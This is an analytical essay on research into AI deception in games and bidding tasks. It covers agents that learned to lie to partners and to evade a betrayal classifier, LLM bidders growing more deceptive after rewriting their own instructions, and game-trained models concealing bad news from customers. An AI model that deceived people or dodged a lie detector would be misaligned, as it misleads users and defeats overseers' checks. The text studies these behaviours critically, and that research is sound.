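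A still more sophisticated receiver recognizes that the sender is only pretending to be random, and tries to appear more demanding than it is by refusing low offers. This works against the pretending sender but fails against the simplest one. The receiver expects a scheming sender, and the simple sender's very low opening offers do not fit that expectation. The receiver therefore mistakes it for a random sender and accepts most of its offers, which never improve.

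Here, too much suspicion made the receiver accept bad deals. Refusing a few offers would have shown it that they responded to pressure, but its false belief gave it no reason to try. The suspicious receiver also needed about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while the simpler receiver needed two.

This failure arises partly because each strategic receiver is designed to assume that any non-random sender reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does, so the suspicious receiver cannot consider that its partner might be simple. An agent that allowed for several levels might avoid this failure. To defend against manipulation by deeper reasoners, *ℵ-IPOMDP* proposes anomaly detection, in which the agent looks for behaviour that does not fit its model of its partner.

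### Penalising betrayal during training

The sanctions in Diplomacy depended on knowing who had broken a contract. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) explored the case where a program has to infer betrayal from behaviour. Each of two agents looks for food in its own small gridworld but can see only the other's, so they have to tell each other where to look. Food that nobody finds moves to a random place in the next round, possibly in the other world. An agent can therefore lie so that its partner misses food, which may then move to the liar's own world. But hunger distorts an agent's messages, so an agent that starves its partner eventually receives unreliable directions.

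Pittaras trained one agent, Alice, for 100,000 steps with a standard policy gradient method. The other agent, Bob, followed a fixed policy of telling the truth. Alice sent more and more false directions as training progressed and earned more reward per step than Bob. Pittaras counted any message that pointed to an empty cell as a betrayal. This would include honest mistakes, but those should have become less common with training. Bob could not retaliate or stop listening, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit unconditional trust.

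Pittaras then trained a classifier to recognise betrayals from records of hunger, rewards and messages. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 68%, compared with 49% for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. Using the classifier to penalise Alice did not work, because the agents learned to bring its betrayal scores close to zero, apparently by exploiting gaps in what it measured.

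A learner can get around a penalty for lying by finding lies that are caught less often. Suppose a lie gains 1 unit and the penalty for being caught is 3. If a classifier catches half of all lies, lying loses 0.5 on average. If the learner finds a kind of lie that is caught only one time in ten, it gains 0.7 on average. Training would then favour lies that are hard to detect.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

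The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* learn without any change to their parameters. A language model competes for a contract over five rounds, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions once. Six models did this across 50 scenarios, while GPT-4o played the client and checked the bidders' statements against their private profiles.

The results below are for bidders whose original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception. Deception density is the share of a bidder's turns that contain a falsehood.

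| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deception density before | Deception density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

*Results from Evolving Deception.*

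After the rewrite, every model became more deceptive and won more often. But deception was already common, with a falsehood in at least 84% of sessions before the rewrite. The higher win rates are hard to interpret because the two bidders' initial rates add up to only about 0.1 on average, even though the client was instructed to choose one of them. One rewrite also cannot establish the paper's claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. That would require showing that honest bidders could not spread through a deceptive population over many generations.

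The scenarios gave bidders a strong reason to lie. In the published example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly agree to the client's terms.

A smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios compared different guidance for the rewrite. Gemini won every contract with guidance to be honest. The researchers also applied strategies developed in one scenario to the other nine. With guidance to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine, while Qwen's win rate with guidance to be honest was 0.67. The paper concludes that deception transfers better than honesty.

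However, bidders with honest guidance still included falsehoods in about 40% of their turns. Among them, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders with neutral guidance. The paper describes this increase as greater rhetorical effort, but it defines the measure as the number of deceptive claims. All the bidders in this comparison also had explicit permission to deceive, so the comparison leaves open whether strictly honest bidding could survive.

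The guidance for honesty included a warning that getting caught would ruin a bidder's reputation, but the game had no such penalty. The client saw only the bidders' statements and never found out whether the winner could deliver. In Diplomacy, breaking contracts also gave agents a large advantage over agents that did not respond to the breach. Letting clients inspect the finished work and share what they find with later clients would test whether honest bidders do better when lies have consequences.

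## Whether results from small environments carry over

Most experiments on deception, like the bidding game in *Evolving Deception*, leave out something that matters in other settings. Each omission tends to bias the results in a particular direction, so readers can partly correct for it.

### What the simplifications do

A deceiver that never adapts is easier to catch than one that learns. The werewolves in *RLupus* gave themselves away by targeting anyone who had voted against them, a habit that learning werewolves might have dropped. Deception looks more effective, though, when the victim never adapts. Path-planning agents that deceived an inexperienced observer did much worse once the observer had learned from enough of their journeys.

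Observers usually know every possible role or goal, and often how common each one is. In the worked example from Rescue the General, one suspicious move raised a blue soldier's estimate that a stranger was red from 20% to 56%. If the soldier had expected only 1% of strangers to be red, the same move would have raised its estimate to 5%. Detection therefore looks faster in games with a known number of deceivers than it would be where deceivers are rare.

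An incomplete list of goals can make an agent look deceptive when it isn't. Suppose an observer considers only a goal on the left and a goal on the right, but the agent walks straight up the grid to a third. The observer keeps assigning a 50% probability to each listed goal, just as it would if the agent were hiding its destination well.

Detection is easier to learn when agents are given the true roles during training, as the modified agents in Hidden Agenda were when they practised predicting roles. Outside games, however, people often find out late, or never, who deceived them. Wins and losses alone give a learner much less information, as Zhang and colleagues found even in a short version of Werewolf, where fewer moves could have caused the result.

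Leaving language out of a game can make deception either easier or harder to detect. DeepRole played Avalon using only proposals, votes and missions, so it could estimate how often each role would make each move. Almost every sentence in a conversation is new, so a listener cannot estimate how often each role would say it, which helps liars. But listeners can also compare players' claims with one another and with the record of the game.

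Resetting a game erases a liar's reputation. The Diplomacy agents that punished broken contracts could do so only until the game ended, so an agent that broke one late lost little. Resets make crude lies look more rewarding than they would be among people who meet again. They also rule out a deceiver that behaves well for years to earn trust it can exploit once, so results from these games may understate how much a patient deceiver can gain.

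Adding players can change the result even if the learning method stays the same. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human game data and no messages between players. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six of those agents. The two kinds of agent seem to have settled on incompatible equilibria. This would not matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium score on average against any opponent.

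Finally, a study with only a few training runs can miss an outcome. Kopparapu and colleagues trained their modified Hidden Agenda agent ten times, and the runs split five, three and two between three outcomes. If those are the true frequencies, a study with four runs per condition, like the one on Rescue the General, would miss at least one outcome 64% of the time.

### Unfamiliar partners

Replacing an agent's training partners can show whether its learned strategy depends on them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents about 85 such tests, built from 21 games. Agents first train together in a game. The researchers then stop the learning and place some of these agents among others they did not train with. The agents being tested are a minority in some tests and a majority in others.

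The rules stay the same, so if an agent's score drops, it is probably because of the new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this design and assumes that agents already know the game. The researchers roughly classify six of the original games as ones where deception could play a part. In one of them, players collect rock, paper or scissors before challenging each other. A player that watches its rival collect can prepare a counter, which makes feints possible.

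Many agents did well in training and badly in the tests. The clearest case was in a version of the stag hunt, where Leibo and colleagues rewarded agents for the group's average return. Some of these agents scored about as well in training as agents rewarded for their own return, but with new partners their scores fell closer to those of an agent that moved at random. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, and this weakness did not show in their training scores.

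These tests did not involve language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that extended the idea to conversation. Twenty-five teams wrote code to guide the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, through situations such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. The final scenarios and many of the partners were new to the agents.

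The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. When a scenario required agents to persuade, negotiate or discourage antisocial behaviour, each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. None of this involved reinforcement learning, so the entrants may have overfitted their code to those scenarios by hand. The contest used one small model, so it provides limited evidence about stronger ones.

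People are the hardest partners to prepare for through self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that agents trained from scratch to communicate would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Even in games without dialogue, self-play agents have done badly with humans when some cooperation was necessary. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, combines self-play with a model of human play. After testing it in a 200-game tournament that included expert players, the researchers report that it performs well with people.

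DeepRole is the main exception, since it trained only by self-play yet did well among human Avalon players. Serrino and colleagues suggest that it coped with unfamiliar play because it recalculates its strategy during the game. That cannot be the whole explanation, since DORA also searches during play. The games' rules may matter more. A failed mission in Avalon proves that a spy took part, whoever the players are, and the two teams never change. In Diplomacy, an agent has to work out which players will cooperate with it, and that depends on their habits.

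### Unfamiliar games and opponents

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether hidden-role skills carry over. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three games and tested it on three others. In all six, a majority tries to find one or two hidden players.

The training games were Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from everyone else. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the rest are trying to guess. The unseen games were Resistance, Spyfall and Chameleon. Resistance resembles Avalon without Merlin. In Spyfall and Chameleon, one player does not know the location or word that the others share.

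The model first learned to imitate the moves of three stronger models in 292 games they had won. It then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses, with a penalty for unreadable answers. In this second stage, it controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side. In the tests, the trained model controlled a whole side. He and colleagues also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training.

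| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, against Gemma | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| Unseen games, against Gemma | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| Majority side, against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
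| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

*Win rates (%) from He and colleagues. The last four rows combine all six games.*

Imitation barely helped on the unseen games, so nearly all of the improvement there came from reinforcement learning. The improvement on the training games also qualifies the finding by Zhang and colleagues that wins and losses are an unreliable training signal. In the study by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning began with a model that already imitated winners. Each update used 288 games, with 36 starting positions played eight times each. Results were compared only between games with the same starting position, which removes much of the luck in which role a player gets.

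The 54.4% win rate on unseen games is a favourable figure. He and colleagues reported the model after 180 updates because it did best on those same games. When they repeated the run, the win rate on unseen games reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below where reinforcement learning had started. With 360 test games, chance would typically move a win rate by two or three points, so it cannot explain the 16-point gap between the two runs after 180 updates.

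Ten further runs with half as many games per update give a better estimate of the typical result. After 240 updates, all ten scored higher on unseen games than after the imitation stage, averaging 45.8% and ranging from 40.6% to 50.8%. Some skill therefore carries over, but the typical gain from reinforcement learning is about 6 percentage points, not 15. Gains on the training games varied much less between runs, and every run reached at least 72%.

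The same variation weakens a comparison between training methods. When the model controlled its whole side during training, it won about 47% of unseen games. He and colleagues conclude that controlling one player works better, but their repeat run with that method did worse.

### Why detection carried over and deception did not

Reinforcement learning raised the majority side's win rate against the unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8, from 40.8% to 57.2%, but left the hidden side's at 37.5%. Imitating three different models had already raised the hidden side's rate from 26.7% to 37.5%. Reinforcement learning against Gemma alone then raised the hidden side's win rate by 22 points against Gemma but did not improve it against Qwen3.8. He et al. suggest that the learned deception had adapted to its training opponent.

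The structure of the games offers another explanation. A hidden player succeeds only if its opponents react as it expects, whereas the majority can gain a great deal by coordinating its own votes. In the Werewolf tests against Gemma, the trained model played all four villagers against two werewolves. After 180 updates, the villagers all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation, and won 36 of those 37. In one game, three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word, and the speech described one of the three as a target.

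Villagers that follow each other this readily do not have to persuade anyone. The head-to-head tests changed the opponents but never the teammates, so they don't show whether the model could detect deceivers as well with unfamiliar teammates. It might even be easy to deceive, since the villagers could follow a werewolf that spoke first.

Some of the hidden side's success also had little to do with deception. The trained spies in Resistance sabotaged 98% of missions after 180 updates but 60% after 240, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. Caught Chameleons could still win by guessing the secret word, which they did 92% of the time after 180 updates and 37% after 240. These two roles account for the whole net loss on unseen games during the last 60 updates, while results on the training games kept improving. He and colleagues describe the decline as ordinary overfitting.

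When the model played the unseen games against the unseen opponent, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 31.9% to 37.5%, a barely statistically significant increase. In a wider tournament of 17 games, the model's rating improved in hidden-role games but did not change significantly in bluffing games or simple matrix games. No humans took part in any of the tests.

### Moving the method out of the game

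Starace and colleagues ask whether a method of deception, once published, could do harm elsewhere. They judge that the bonus for lowering suspicion in Rescue the General has high internal validity, because it demonstrably produces deception in the game. But they rate its ecological validity near zero, meaning it could not work in the natural settings where harm would occur. The bonus depends on discrete actions, a stable group with known roles, and observers that reason in probabilities. They judge Solly similarly, because its bluffs depend on a fixed list of bids and a challenge that reveals the truth.

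The same paper warns that techniques from low-stakes games are "directly transferable" to harmful uses. It compares agents in social deduction games to disinformation campaigns, and it compares chatbots that befriend players to tools for identity theft.

These claims can both be true if we distinguish a trained agent from the process that produced it. Starace and colleagues draw this distinction for Cicero and the Werewolf agent that Xu, Gu and colleagues trained in 2025. They argue that the trained agents are tied to their games, but that someone could use the same process to produce deceptive text for another purpose. They therefore rate both agents as riskier than Rescue the General.

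The distinction only partly resolves the conflict. Rescue the General is itself a hidden-role game, so the general warning should apply to it, yet its rating implies that the method is too specialised to transfer to other settings. The impostors that Sarkar and colleagues trained in Among Us suggest that the basic idea can transfer at least partly. Their reward for making crewmates less sure of the impostor's guilt has the same aim as red's bonus, but it works on free text instead of a few physical actions. Among Us still had a stable group, known roles and beliefs that the researchers could read out as probabilities, so it relaxed only one of the three requirements.

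Neither claim rests on an experiment that moved a method from a game to a real setting. Starace and colleagues describe ecological validity as a judgement, and they judged it themselves in eight case studies, using their own framework. Their warning about transfer draws on their review of 18 papers about deception in games, in which they found training methods and objectives similar to those in harmful applications. Because the review excluded papers on propaganda and advertising, it can show this similarity but not that anyone has successfully moved a method from a game to such an application.

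The papers are also hard to compare, because 39% of them do not formally define deception and the three largely separate fields they come from share no measures of success. A "deceptive" agent may merely hide its goal in one paper and tell lies in another, so their success rates do not show which method would be more dangerous in other environments.

He and colleagues provide some direct evidence from outside games. They tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper.

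| Response | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 23.9 |
| Partial lie | 22.4 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Outright falsehood | 62.1 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 30.8 |

*Percentage of dialogues, from He and colleagues. Partial lies include concealing facts and giving vague answers.*

Reinforcement learning on the games did not significantly change how often the assistant was truthful, but it replaced many outright falsehoods with concealment and vagueness. The model's play as a hidden player had changed in a similar way. Between imitation and 180 updates, the share of its speeches that contained a statement it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. Other players can check a false statement against the record more easily than they can refute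 a suspicion.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that training in a game affects only how a system plays that game. An agent trained only to move around a grid cannot talk to a customer, but a language model uses the same parameters in every conversation. One caveat is that another language model, GPT-6-Luna, both played the customer and judged the answers.

### What small experiments can settle

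Researchers can isolate a cause in a small environment, which they can rarely do in a realistic one. Gleave and colleagues could hold constant what the runner saw of its opponent without changing the rest of the game, and Blumenkamp and Prorok could remove the competition for reward. When He and colleagues used an unfamiliar opponent, they could not isolate a cause this way, because Qwen3.8 differs from Gemma in strength, style and training. The flat result for the hidden side could reflect any of these differences.

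Small examples can also refute general claims. The small game by Deng and colleagues shows that low regret does not always protect a learner, however large the learner is.

Impossibility theorems carry over particularly well when they make no assumptions about the algorithm. The mirror-world argument by Everitt and colleagues applies to a large neural network as much as to a tabular learner, because it concerns what any learner could infer from the same observations. The argument requires that the learner cannot rule out the mirror world, but an agent with an independent source of information often can.

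Safety guarantees are harder to carry over because they usually depend on how the learner works. Deng and colleagues proved a limit on how far no-swap-regret learners can be exploited, but it doesn't cover a language model trained on wins and losses unless someone proves that the model is such a learner. Similarly, the test for whether an attacker can poison rewards with little total change to them could give different results for different linear approximations of the same control task.
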